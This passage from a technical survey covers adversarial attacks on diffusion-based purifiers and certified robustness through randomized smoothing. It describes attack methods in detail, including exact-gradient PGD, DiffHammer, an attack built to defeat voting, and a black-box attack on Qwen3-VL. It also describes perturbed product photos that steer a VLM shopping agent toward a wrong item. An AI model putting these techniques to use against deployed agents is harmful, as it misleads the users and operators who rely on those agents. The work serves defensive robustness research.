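Nie and colleagues attacked DiffPure with knowledge of the purifier. To save memory, they computed gradients with the adjoint method, which solves a second equation backwards through the purification instead of storing every step. They also tried Square Attack, which needs no gradients, and took DiffPure's good results as direct evidence that gradient masking was not a problem. This argument is weak because Square Attack may be a poor attack on a purifier. A later purifier scored 89.4% under Square Attack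 and 55.8% under a gradient-based attack.

Lee and Kim (2023) proposed that later purifier in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, where they first re-tested DiffPure. The adjoint method gives exact gradients in theory, but numerical errors can make them inaccurate in practice. Lee and Kim instead gave the attacker a copy of the purifier that removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. The attacker can then store all the steps in memory and compute the copy's gradient directly. They ran PGD for 200 rounds and averaged over 20 purifications in each round.

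DiffPure's accuracy was 46.8%, compared with 74.4% under the adjoint method, 81.5% under BPDA and 63.6% under AutoAttack, all at the same budget. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes another purifier, reports 45.8% in a separate re-test of DiffPure.

The choice of attack can also mislead people who design purifiers. GDMP is a variant of DiffPure that pulls the purified picture back towards the incoming one, to preserve its content. Lee and Kim compared two ways of measuring how close the two pictures are, called MSE and SSIM:

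| GDMP on CIFAR-10 | Clean | BPDA | PGD with direct gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pull | 87.7% | 75.2% | 38.4% |
| Pull, MSE | 90.0% | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| Pull, SSIM | 93.8% | 74.0% | 6.9% |

Pulling the output towards the input image probably restores part of the attack, because that image contains the perturbation. A designer who saw only the clean and BPDA results would still choose the last row.

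*DiffAttack* (2023) describes an attack tailored to the diffusion process. It also reports that accuracy under attack was highest when purifiers added a moderate amount of noise. Those that added little were especially vulnerable, partly because their gradients are easier to compute, and those that added a lot lost too much accuracy on clean inputs.

In 2024, Wang, Fu and colleagues pointed out in *DiffHammer* that averaging gradients can weaken an attack. Suppose half of the possible purifications lead to a wrong answer if a certain pixel becomes brighter, and the other half if it becomes darker. The average gradient for that pixel is about zero, although either change would fool the classifier half the time. Their attack looks for the largest group of purifications that share a weakness and mainly follows the gradients from that group. Against DiffPure with a larger classifier, the average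 accuracy of a single purification was 42.5% under this attack, compared with 52.7% under PGD.

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, then found errors in the software earlier teams had used to compute gradients. A rounding problem, for example, probably made some programs call the diffusion model at slightly different time steps when computing the gradient than when purifying the image. Other programs ignored how the input image guides a purifier such as GDMP. Kassis and colleagues corrected these errors and ran many purifications in parallel, which made averaging faster.

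The table below shows DiffPure's results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The classifier behind the purifier is either WRN-28-10 or the larger WRN-70-16.

| Test | Classifier | What has to be correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjoint gradients | WRN-28-10 | One purified copy | 74.4% |
| Lee and Kim | WRN-28-10 | One purified copy | 46.8% |
| Lee and Kim | WRN-70-16 | One purified copy | 51.1% |
| Wang, Fu and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | One copy, average of ten | 42.5% |
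| Wang, Fu and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | All ten copies | 22.7% |
| Kassis and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | All ten copies | 17.2% |
| Kassis and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | The majority of ten | 39.5% |

When Kassis and colleagues combined DiffHammer's strategy with their corrected gradients, only 10.2% of the images survived all ten purifications, even fewer than the 17.2% reported above. They regard the difference as random variation and argue that specialized strategies are unnecessary once the gradients are right. But each of these figures is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, so the lowest is the most informative, even if the strategy is unnecessary.

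Kassis and colleagues also prove a theorem about why the attacks work. Purifiers are supposed to turn any input into a natural-looking picture. According to the theorem, an attacker with accurate gradients also influences the diffusion model's behaviour and so steers its output towards pictures that the classifier gets wrong. This undermines the idea that the purifier is a fixed filter that an attacker can only try to evade. However, the theorem doesn't show that a successful perturbation exists within any given budget, so the case against DiffPure still depends on the measurements.

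### Ten tries or a majority vote

If an altered image fools one purification in five, a single attempt fails 80% of the time. But an attacker who submits it ten times has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, chance of succeeding at least once. Wang, Fu and colleagues found that for 46% of images, the attack fooled DiffPure on some purifications but not on others, so testing such an image once gives little idea of the risk.

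Retries matter in some applications, such as a login system, where one success is enough, or a spam filter that doesn't limit attempts. The ten-copy test is also strict, since DiffPure classified only 76.6% of clean images correctly all ten times.

A defender can purify an image several times and take a majority vote. This helps when the attack fools a minority of purifications, but does harm when it fools most of them. With nine independent copies, the majority is wrong only about 2% of the time if each copy has a 20% chance of being misclassified, but 73% of the time if that chance is 60%.

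Kassis and colleagues recommend taking a vote across several purified copies rather than relying on a single purification. With voting, DiffPure's accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was 39.5%, more than twice its accuracy when all ten copies had to be classified correctly. This is no better than the 42.5% that Wang, Fu and colleagues measured for a single purification with a different attack. Lee and Kim also found that combining several runs raised clean accuracy by as much as eight points but left accuracy under attack about the same. Voting seems to remove the attacker's advantage from retrying without making the average answer much more robust. On ImageNet at 4/255, DiffPure's accuracy under attack was about 30% with a vote over eight copies.

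This vote carries no guarantee. Randomized smoothing also uses a vote, but it takes many more samples and has a proof that relates the winning margin to how much the input may change.

### Replies from the defenders

Lee and Kim changed the purifier to clean each image eight times in a row, with little noise at first and more towards the end, and to combine ten such runs. This raised accuracy from 46.8% to 55.8% with the smaller classifier. They attacked their own purifier with approximate gradients, so a more exact attack might lower this figure, as it did for DiffPure.

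MimicDiffusion generates a new picture from pure noise and uses the incoming image only as a guide. The original paper reported 92.7% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. That evaluation failed in much the same way as CLIPure's, because the guidance is a gradient and the attack did not differentiate through it. When Kassis and colleagues included the missing derivative, they measured 25.8% accuracy under a vote over 128 copies, and only 2.7% of the images were classified correctly every time they were purified.

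Kassis and colleagues also designed an attack to defeat voting. It makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels, which the purifier's noise does not easily cover up. The attack limits these changes with a measure of visual similarity instead of an ℓ∞ budget. DiffPure with a vote kept 3.1% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet. These results aren't comparable with those at 8/255, because the attacker may change individual pixels by more than 8 steps. They also don't favour adversarial training, since an adversarially trained classifier kept only 0.8% under the same attack.

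*TARO* (2026) introduces a purifier and tests it against this attack. A version of DiffPure scored 0.0% on CIFAR-10, while TARO remained substantially more robust, according to its developers. Given what happened to DiffPure and MimicDiffusion, it would be sensible to wait for an independent test before relying on this result.

Most of these attacks require gradients through both the purifier and the classifier. When a VLM replaces the classifier, calculating these gradients takes a great deal of computation, and they may vanish or explode as they pass through the diffusion model. *PureProof* (2026) presents a targeted black-box attack for this situation, tested on systems that include Qwen3-VL-8B behind DiffPure and GDMP. An attacker may therefore be able to get past a purifier without the detailed access assumed in the tests on classifiers.

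### Purifiers in front of a shopping agent

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* examines a more practical case, in which an agent uses Qwen3-VL-8B to read a rendered web-shop page of 960×540 pixels and choose the requested product from five cards. The attacker controls the photo on one wrong card and tries to make the agent choose it. The attacker may change the photo by up to 64/255, which is visible, but two people who labelled the altered photos recognized the products as well as before. In a second task, the agent answers questions about text in TextVQA photographs, and the attacker may change the whole photograph by up to 8/255.

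Most of the tests use a purifier called Divide-and-Conquer (DC), which adds more noise to the parts of the image that the model attends to. DC normally shrinks the image to 256×256 pixels, the size that its diffusion model accepts. The alternative is to cut the image into overlapping tiles of that size, purify each one and put them back together.

On clean TextVQA photographs, shrinking lowered accuracy by 35.7 points and tiling by 4.0. This comparison does not isolate the effect of shrinking, because the shrinking version used a vote over 8 purifications and the tiled version a vote over 20. When the tiled version averaged only four purifications, it lost 10.8 points. Shrinking still appears to account for most of the loss, plausibly because small letters disappear when a picture shrinks. On shop pages, where the agent relies on photos rather than small letters, the losses were 16.5 points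 with shrinking and 3.0 with tiling.

Tiling doesn't always solve the problem. With a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, shrinking lowered the TextVQA score by 58.8 points, and tiling still lowered it by about 26.5. The 20-fold vote is also slow. A shortened version of DC takes 1.4 seconds to purify one TextVQA photograph, so 20 purifications take about 28 seconds if they run one after the other. The full version takes 64 seconds for a single purification.

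The next test, on shop pages, compared the shortened DC with JPEG compression, coarser colour values and random noise, each at a strength that reduced clean accuracy no more than DC did. The attacker did not know the defence but optimized the photos to survive the compression and rescaling that websites commonly apply. Accuracy was 85.0% with DC and 40.0% with the best of the simple methods. On new pages with different products, under a broader set of attacks, the figures were 83.2% and 44.0%.

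Removing DC's attention mask changed accuracy by no more than chance would explain. The amount of noise did matter. A purifier with a fixed noise level of 0.048 kept 33.3%, and one with 0.175 kept 75.0%. SSNI, a purifier that estimates the level for each image, added too little noise because its estimate hardly rises when a perturbation is smooth. DiffCAP, which had done well on LLaVA at small budgets, kept only about 30%, roughly the same as very mild JPEG compression.

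In the following test, the attacker knew the defence and optimized through it on the same page for 60 rounds, with two random draws per round. Each result is the worst from the old and new attacks. "Clean cost" is the accuracy lost on unaltered pages, in points.

| Defence | Clean cost | Unaware attacker | Aware attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC | 3.0 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| DC, more noise outside the mask | 5.3 | 89.2% | 80.8% |
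| Fixed noise level of 0.2 | 4.0 | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Random noise, 16/255 | 3.4 | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| SSNI (20 pages) | 2.5 | 45.0% | 30.0% |
| DiffCAP (20 pages) | 1.0 | 25.0% | 10.0% |

(DC's 87.5% comes from a larger set of attacks than the 85.0% above. More attacks cannot make the worst case better, so the difference presumably comes from the purifier's random draws.)

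DC lost 30 points but kept its lead of about 45 points over the simple methods. The test used only 60 pages, so DC's true accuracy under this attack could plausibly be from 45% to 70%, and better attacks could lower it further.

To check whether 60 rounds were enough, the study ran the attack for 180 rounds, with an additional restart, on 20 pages. Accuracy with the fixed noise level fell from 95.0% to 80.0%, so 60 rounds had not been enough in that case. DC's accuracy fell only from 97.5% to 95.0%. However, DC was already far more accurate on these 20 pages than on the full set of 60, where its accuracy was 57.5%, so the check provides little evidence about the pages where DC is vulnerable.

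A second check varied the budget on ten pages. DC's accuracy was 70% at 8/255 and 16/255, 75% at 24/255 and 30% at 128/255. The small rise amounts to half a page and may be noise, and a steep fall at the largest budget is what one would expect from a working attack. (Even an unlimited attacker might not reach zero here, because the right product is still on the page.)

The version of DC with more noise outside the mask has the best result in the table, at 80.8%. The extra noise may remove more of the perturbation, or it may just make the gradients harder to use. The study reports neither check for this version, so we can't tell which.

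Partial knowledge of the defence can help an attacker. On TextVQA at 8/255, JPEG at quality 20 kept 70.6% when the attacker had prepared images for qualities from 60 to 95, but only 58.5% when the attacker added images prepared for qualities from 10 to 95. In the second case, the attacker knew that the defender might use a low quality, but not which one.

Small parts of the image account for much of both the attacks' success and the accuracy lost to purification. An attack that altered only the letters in TextVQA photographs succeeded on half of the images, compared with 5% when it altered an equal area without text. On shop pages, purifying only the product photos reduced clean accuracy as much as purifying the whole page, so a defender can't preserve accuracy by leaving the rest of the page unpurified.

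### Adversarial training under the same tests

Adversarially trained classifiers hold up better when the attack improves. Lee and Kim compared the two approaches on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with the smaller classifier:

| Defence | Clean | AutoAttack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.5% | 63.4% | 66.0% |
| DiffPure | 90.1% | 63.6% | 46.8% |
| Lee and Kim's purifier | 90.2% | 70.5% | 55.8% |

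Under AutoAttack, DiffPure looks as good as adversarial training, and the newer purifier looks better than both. When each defence is judged by the lower of its two results, adversarial training leads DiffPure by almost 17 points and the newer purifier by more than seven. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the best adversarially trained model scored 60.9%, compared with 49.7% for the newer purifier and 34.3% for DiffPure.

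ImageNet is a possible exception. At 4/255, Lee and Kim's purifier kept 42.2% accuracy under attack, compared with 39.1% for the best adversarially trained model, and its clean accuracy was about seven points higher. The purifier's lead under attack may not survive a stronger attack. PGD ran for only 20 rounds in the ImageNet test, and Kassis and colleagues later measured much lower accuracies for DiffPure on ImageNet, although with other classifiers.

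The difference arises partly because an adversarially trained model is easier to attack properly. It has no random step, and one forward and one backward pass give its exact gradient, so even early tests measured its robustness fairly accurately. Stronger attacks still find more failures, as the ensemble did with FARE, but it found them by targeting several correct captions, not by repairing a broken gradient.

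The two defences also seem to resist attacks in different ways. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested attackers who also know the purifier's random draws, and concludes that purifiers rely on randomness to evade attacks and are poor at removing perturbations. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* finds that purifiers rarely restore the model's response to the clean image and more often smooth the perturbation out. Randomness protects against an attacker who prepares for a single draw, but an attacker who averages over many draws can overcome much of that protection.

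Using better gradients, Lee and Kim found that adding a purifier to an adversarially trained classifier made it less robust, although Nie and colleagues had reported that combining the two defences helped. One such classifier had 69.0% accuracy under attack on its own and 58.2% with a purifier in front of it, and more noise lowered this to 53.0%. Wang, Fu and colleagues got a similar result with another classifier, whose accuracy fell from 60.0% to about 52% for a single purification and 35% for all ten. The purifier probably alters details that the classifier needs, while the classifier already resists most of what the purifier could remove. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* proposes training the diffusion model itself on adversarial perturbations, so that it learns to remove them, and reports that this made purifiers more robust.

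## How does randomized smoothing prove robustness?

Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common class. A theorem gives the exact limit on how far a change of a given ℓ2 size can shift the vote. If the winning class leads by enough, no change below a certain ℓ2 size can overturn the result.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved this limit. Two earlier teams had shown that smoothing gives a guarantee, but with smaller radii. Write f for the ordinary classifier (the base classifier) and η for Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g is

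$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; P\left(f(x+\eta) = c\right), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f predicts most often when noise is added to x. Colour values run from 0 to 1, so σ = 0.5 means noise with a standard deviation of about 127 on the 0 to 255 scale. This is about four times as strong as DiffPure's noise at t = 0.075.

### The worst classifier that fits the votes

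Suppose f answers "dog" for a share p of the noisy copies of a photograph x. If an attacker changes the photograph to x + δ, the noisy copies cluster around x + δ instead. If the shift is small, the two clusters overlap heavily. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain that although a small change can alter the output of f arbitrarily, it cannot alter the distribution of noisy images very much.

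A proof needs to know how far the share of "dog" could fall. Since f is too complicated to analyse, the proof considers every conceivable classifier that answers "dog" for at least a share p of the copies around x, and finds the one with the lowest share around x + δ. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result about statistical tests from 1933, identifies this worst classifier. For each possible noisy image z, it compares the probability of z after the shift with its probability before:

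$$\frac{P_{\text{after}}(z)}{P_{\text{before}}(z)} = \exp\left(\frac{2\,\delta\cdot(z-x) - \|\delta\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The worst classifier assigns the label "dog" to the images with the lowest ratio, up to a share p of the original cluster, and a different label to all other images. The "dog" images then make up a share p of the cluster before the shift and the smallest possible share after it.

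The ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x, where Φ⁻¹ again converts a probability into standard deviations. The attack moves the centre of the cluster towards this boundary by ‖δ‖₂. After the attack, the share of "dog" is at least

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

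"Dog" keeps its majority as long as this is more than one half, which is the case whenever ‖δ‖₂ is smaller than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

R is the certified radius. (A system can also use a threshold other than one half, as Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) do in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*.)

The formula underestimates the radius when the other votes split among several classes, because it counts them all as votes for a single class. If we also know that no other class has a share above p₂, the radius is σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)). With 60% for the winning class and at most 10% for any other, this gives 0.77σ, while the simpler formula gives 0.25σ.

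Cohen and colleagues also proved that the vote shares alone cannot guarantee a larger radius. For any change larger than the radius, some classifier with the same vote shares gives a different answer after the change. If the base classifier has two classes and a flat boundary, R is exactly the distance to that boundary.

A particular network may still be much more robust than its certificate guarantees. For example, a classifier of points on a line might answer B within 0.61 of zero and A everywhere else. With σ = 1, A gets about 54% of the votes at zero, so the certified radius is only 0.1. But moving away from zero in either direction increases A's share, so no change to the input could alter the smoothed answer. The certificate doesn't reflect this because the proof uses no information about the classifier except the votes. This is also the method's main advantage, since the proof holds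 for any f, including networks with billions of parameters.

### From votes to a radius

For a neural network, nobody can compute p exactly, so a program has to estimate it from a sample. Cohen and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and note the most frequent class.
2. Draw a larger, fresh set of n noisy copies and count the votes for that class.
3. From the count, compute a lower confidence bound on p. The bound may exceed the true share with a probability of at most α.
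4. If the bound is above one half, insert it into the formula and return the class and its radius. Otherwise, abstain.

The second set has to be fresh because a class can come first in a small sample partly by chance. Counting the same votes again would tend to overstate that class's share.

Suppose σ = 0.5, n = 10,000 and α = 0.001, and 9,900 of the copies get the answer "dog". The lower bound is the value of p at which a count of at least 9,900 would have probability 0.001, which is about 0.9865. This corresponds to 2.21 standard deviations, so R = 0.5 × 2.21, or about 1.11. Using the observed share of 0.99 directly would have given a radius of 1.16.

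The guaranteed share falls quickly as the attack approaches this radius, from 89% for an attack of size 0.5 to 58% for one of size 1.0. Cohen and colleagues note that a change of size 1.0 could move 1,000 pixel values by 8 steps each, or one pixel value across its whole range.

Even if the classifier had labeled all 10,000 copies "dog", the true share could still be slightly below 1. If the true share is p, the chance that all n copies are labeled "dog" is pⁿ. Setting this equal to α gives a lower bound of α^(1/n), or 0.9993, which corresponds to 3.20 standard deviations and a radius of 1.60. No image can get a larger certificate with this σ, α and number of copies, even if the classifier gives the same answer to every possible input.

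| Noisy copies | Radius with 99% of the votes | Radius with a unanimous vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 1.11 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 1.14 | 1.91 |

Adding more copies raises the cap more and more slowly. Doubling it from 1.6 to 3.2 through sampling alone would take almost 90 billion copies. Doubling σ also doubles the cap and requires no extra computation, but the classifier then has to recognize much noisier images.

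### Abstentions, errors and unseen originals

Certifying an image is slow. With a mid-sized network, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds for each ImageNet photograph, using 100,000 noisy copies. For everyday use they propose a faster procedure that returns the winning class without a radius, or abstains if the winner is not clearly ahead of the runner-up. With 100 copies and σ = 0.25, it took 0.15 seconds per photograph and abstained on 12% of them. With 10,000 copies it abstained on 1%.

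An attacker can make the classifier abstain without violating the certificate. In the worked example, an attack of size 1.0 could reduce the share of votes for "dog" to 58%. If one other class got all the remaining votes, the faster procedure, which uses 100 copies, would need at least 67 votes for the winner and would abstain about 95% of the time. It would almost never return the wrong class, but that many abstentions may be unacceptable in a system that has to act on every image. With 10,000 copies, the procedure would almost never abstain on a lead of this size.

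The value α limits the chance that an unlucky sample produces a certificate that is too large. With α = 0.001, we expect at most one such error in 1,000 runs. Lowering α to one in a million reduces the radius in the example only slightly, from 1.11 to 1.08. This limit on errors applies only if the attacker can't predict the random noise. An attacker who knew the noise in advance could search for an image that fails on those particular noisy copies.

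A certified answer can also be wrong. If f classifies 99% of the noisy copies of a dog image as "cat", the smoothed classifier returns "cat" with a radius of 1.11, and no attack within that radius will change that answer. Researchers can exclude such cases from certified accuracy because they have labels for the test images, but a deployed system has no labels for its inputs.

A deployed system may also receive an image that an attacker has already changed. It computes the radius around the image it receives, so the certificate covers the original only if the original lies within that radius. If we know independently that the attacker can change an image by at most 0.5, and the received image has a radius of 1.11, then the original would have had the same answer. But an attacker who made a change of size 2 could have moved an image of a dog deep into the region classified as "cat", where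 the radius may also be 1.11. The certificate would still be true of the received image, but it would not cover the original, and we could not detect the attack from it.

Apart from sampling error, an attack reduces an image's certified radius by at most the size of the attack. For example, a photograph with a radius of 1.11 still has a radius of at least 0.61 after an attack of size 0.5.

### Training the classifier on noise

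The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radius is useful only if that classifier labels noisy images correctly, which ordinary classifiers often fail to do. Noise with σ = 0.5 moves a 224×224 image by an ℓ2 distance of about 194, far beyond anything in a normal training set. If the votes are spread over many classes, the system abstains or certifies a tiny radius.

Larger images tolerate more noise. Shrinking an image from 224×224 to 56×56 pixels averages blocks of 16 pixels, which cuts the noise to a quarter. The large image with σ = 1 therefore contains at least as much information as the small one with σ = 0.25, and the same vote gives a radius four times as large at the higher σ.

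The direct remedy is to add the same kind of noise to the training images, as Cohen and colleagues did for their ImageNet classifiers. Their best model for a radius of 0.5 had 49% certified accuracy and 67% clean accuracy. For a radius of 3.0, the best model had 12% certified accuracy and 44% clean accuracy. A higher σ makes large radii possible but makes more photographs unrecognizable, so the designer has to choose which radii matter.

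### Putting a diffusion model in front

The other remedy, denoised smoothing, removes the noise before the image reaches the classifier and leaves the classifier unchanged. Salman and colleagues (2020) trained denoisers for this. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) instead combined a public diffusion model with BEiT, a public image classifier, and retrained neither for ImageNet. The diffusion model denoises each noisy copy, the classifier labels it, and the program counts the labels.

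The two methods describe noise slightly differently. Smoothing adds noise at full contrast, whereas a diffusion model expects an image with reduced contrast. The program therefore multiplies the noisy image by a factor k and chooses the diffusion model's noise level so that

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1-k^2}{k^2}$$

On the diffusion model's scale from −1 to 1, σ = 0.5 becomes 1.0, and k is 0.71.

Carlini and colleagues run the diffusion model only once per copy and use its first estimate of the clean image, which is blurry but mostly faithful to the original. The usual many-step process gives a sharper picture, but it adds fresh noise at each step and often adds details that weren't in the original, sometimes turning the subject into something else. A different process that adds no noise between steps did better than the single step on CIFAR-10. With σ = 1.0, it raised one classifier's accuracy on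 denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8%, but needed 35 runs of the diffusion model for each copy.

Surprisingly, training a denoiser on additional noise levels that it will never have to remove improves accuracy. At σ = 0.5, accuracy was 60.1% with a denoiser trained only on that level and 72.3% with one trained on the full range used for diffusion models.

Denoised images still differ from the photographs the classifier was trained on. When Carlini and colleagues briefly retrained a CIFAR-10 classifier on denoised images, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 rose from 55.7% to 63.8%. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) traces part of this mismatch to the denoiser misestimating the noise. Its method corrects for this and, according to the paper, achieves the best certified results so far for smoothing with diffusion models.

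### Why DiffPure has no certificate

Apart from the change in contrast, the noise DiffPure adds to an image is one draw of the noise that smoothing uses. Cohen's theorem allows the base classifier f to be random, so the whole DiffPure pipeline, including its fresh noise, could serve as f.

But DiffPure normally purifies an image once, which gives one vote and no useful bound on p. Kassis and colleagues tested a majority vote over ten purified copies, which also comes with practically no guarantee. Even when all ten copies agree, the lower bound on p is only 0.501 at α = 0.001, and the certified radius for σ = 0.5 is 0.0015.

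If the denoiser in DiffPure draws a cat's face on a dog, the system's single answer may be wrong. When the same mistake happens in smoothing, the correct class loses only one of thousands of votes. Frequent mistakes can lower the radius, cause an abstention or even produce a wrong answer, but they cannot invalidate the certificate, because the proof doesn't depend on how faithful the denoiser's pictures are or how well anyone has attacked the system.

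Another problem is that DiffCAP chooses the noise level σ separately for each image. The theorem requires the same σ for the original and every altered version, and an attacker might be able to change DiffCAP's choice. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) shows how to vary σ without losing the guarantee. One smoothed classifier picks the noise level, with a certificate that the choice will not change within some radius. A second smoothed classifier then classifies the image at that level. The final certified radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' radii, and the two certificates' chances of error add up.

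### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

Carlini and colleagues tested their combination on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using 10,000 noisy copies of each. The columns show the certified accuracy at each ℓ2 radius. At radius 0, this is the share of unaltered images classified correctly.

| Noise σ | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
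| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The zeros come from the cap on the radius. With 10,000 copies, no photograph can be certified beyond a radius of 0.8 for σ = 0.25 or 1.6 for σ = 0.5.

The next table compares these results with other smoothing methods. DRT, from 2021, trains several classifiers together for smoothing. For every method except that of Sun and colleagues, each column gives the result of the best model at that radius, so no single system achieves all the results in its row.

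| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| DRT | 46.8% | 44.4% | 39.8% | 30.4% | 23.4% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Sun and colleagues | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% | |

Diffusion models bring a large gain at small radii. Carlini and colleagues say their method performs best at radii up to 2, but DRT is slightly ahead from 1.5 and far ahead at 3.0. They suspect that under very strong noise, the diffusion model generates features of the wrong class.

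The main advantage of Sun and colleagues' method is that one system covers all radii from 0.5 to 2.0. They report relative gains of 9% to 17% at radii up to 1.5 over an earlier method that also varies σ. But in their tests, a fixed σ of 0.5 did better than their method at these radii, with certified accuracies of 64.4%, 52.4% and 34.8%. The fixed σ certified nothing at 2.0, where their method certified 17.0%. Choosing σ increased computing time on CIFAR-10 by about 60%.

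### Verification without sampling

Exact verifiers either find a permitted change that alters a network's answer or prove that none exists. In many networks, each unit either passes its input on or outputs zero. A verifier may have to consider every combination of these two states, and 100 units that could be in either state have about 10³⁰ combinations. Good solvers can rule out many combinations at once, but in 2019, Cohen and colleagues knew of no exact method that worked beyond about 100,000 unit outputs. Bound-propagation verifiers save time by tracking only a range of possible values for each unit. The ranges don't record how units depend on each other. If x lies between −1 and 1, then x + (−x) is always 0, but adding the two ranges gives −2 to 2. Such errors grow from layer to layer until the final ranges allow almost any answer. More careful methods track some of these dependencies,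 but they take more computation and need rules for each type of layer. Seferis and colleagues write that most formal verifiers still handle only models much smaller than those in practical use.

Networks built for verification can be much larger. Each layer of such a network provably never increases the distance between two inputs, so the lead of the winning class directly gives a certified radius. Certification takes a single run of the network and has no sampling error. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this approach to two billion parameters. On ImageNet, one model had a certified accuracy of 41.2% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 (about 0.14), and another had 22.4% at 1.0. Smoothing with a diffusion model reached 54.3% at 1.0, though its classifier had trained on more data.

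LipNeXt does not make existing VLMs verifiable. It avoids attention, the operation that lets a model combine information from different patches or words, because there is no simple limit on how much attention can amplify a change. LLaVA uses attention in both its CLIP encoder and its language model, so a replacement would have to be designed and trained. Hu and colleagues leave training on image-text pairs to future work. Smoothing can certify an existing model without any knowledge of its layers, but it has to run the model thousands of times for each image.

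## What can be certified when the output is text or features?

The smoothing theorem needs a classifier that gives each noisy copy of an image one label from a fixed list, because the certified radius depends on how often the same label comes up. CLIP meets this condition for a fixed set of captions, but users may want to change the captions. An MLLM that writes sentences does not. If every sentence counted as a label, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would give about 10⁴⁵ labels for ten-token answers alone. "A dog on the grass" and "a dog is standing on grass" would split the vote, and probably no sentence would get more than half.

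One can choose a fixed set of captions before computing a certificate, reduce each written answer to a label, or certify the encoder's features instead of the answer.

### CLIP with a fixed list of captions

CLIP with a fixed list of captions is an ordinary classifier, so the theorem applies without changes. Changing the list changes the classifier, even if the user only replaces "a photo of a ship" with "a picture of a ship", so the old certificate no longer holds. In *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing*, Nirala, Joshi and colleagues (2023) needed 67 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph with 100,000 noisy copies, and they looked for ways to avoid repeating this for every new list.

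Their main method, Open Vocabulary Certification (OVC), stores CLIP's embeddings of all the noisy copies. These embeddings don't depend on the captions, so for a new list the program only has to encode the captions, compare them with the stored embeddings and recount the votes. This takes 1.44 seconds and gives exactly the same certificate as starting again. The speedup is larger for slower encoders, reaching a factor of about 1,000 for the slowest one they tested.

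OVC's main drawback is storage, at 205 MB per image for each noise level. The first certificate for any image also takes the full time, so OVC suits a photo archive searched with many different captions better than a camera feed where each image is used once. Because all certificates for an image share the same noise, one unlucky draw can make several certified radii too large. Each certificate has at most an α chance of being wrong, but that limit no longer applies if someone tries many lists and keeps the one with the largest radius.

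A second method reuses votes instead of embeddings. Suppose "ship" got at least 99% of the votes with an old list, and the new list gives a different answer on at most 1% of the noisy copies. Then "ship" gets at least 98% with the new list, and the certified radius falls only from 2.33σ to 2.05σ. The program uses 10,000 copies, with the same noise as before, to estimate how often the two lists give different answers. If it finds no old list whose answers differ on less than 1% of the copies, it runs the full procedure.

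This saved little time. At σ = 0.25, only about 30% of ImageNet photographs had a close enough match among 70 old lists, and certification became 1.3 times faster on average. At σ = 1.0 it became slightly slower. Similar wording did not reliably indicate a match, since lists with almost identical text embeddings often produced very different vote shares. The method also uses the same 10,000 copies to pick the closest of the 70 lists and to bound the disagreement, which makes the bound somewhat too optimistic. A stricter confidence level would fix that.

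Nirala and colleagues also tried replacing the stored embeddings with a normal distribution that has the same mean and covariance. This needs only 8.4 MB per image and is 137 times faster than the standard procedure, but the radii it produces are not certified, because the real embeddings may not follow a normal distribution. Some were larger than the certified radii. Lowering the winner's vote share by 1% removed these overestimates in the tests, but there is no proof that it always will.

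None of these shortcuts makes CLIP more robust. Its certified accuracy dropped considerably as the noise increased, because CLIP learned from clean images. The radii also apply to images after CLIP's preprocessing, which divides colour values by about 0.27, so a radius of 0.5 on that scale is about 0.13 on the usual scale from 0 to 1. Preprocessing also enlarges each side of the small CIFAR-10 images sevenfold, which shrinks the radius for the original image by roughly another factor of seven. When Nirala and colleagues certified CLIP on the original pixel scale, they found very limited robustness.

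### Learning captions that tolerate noise

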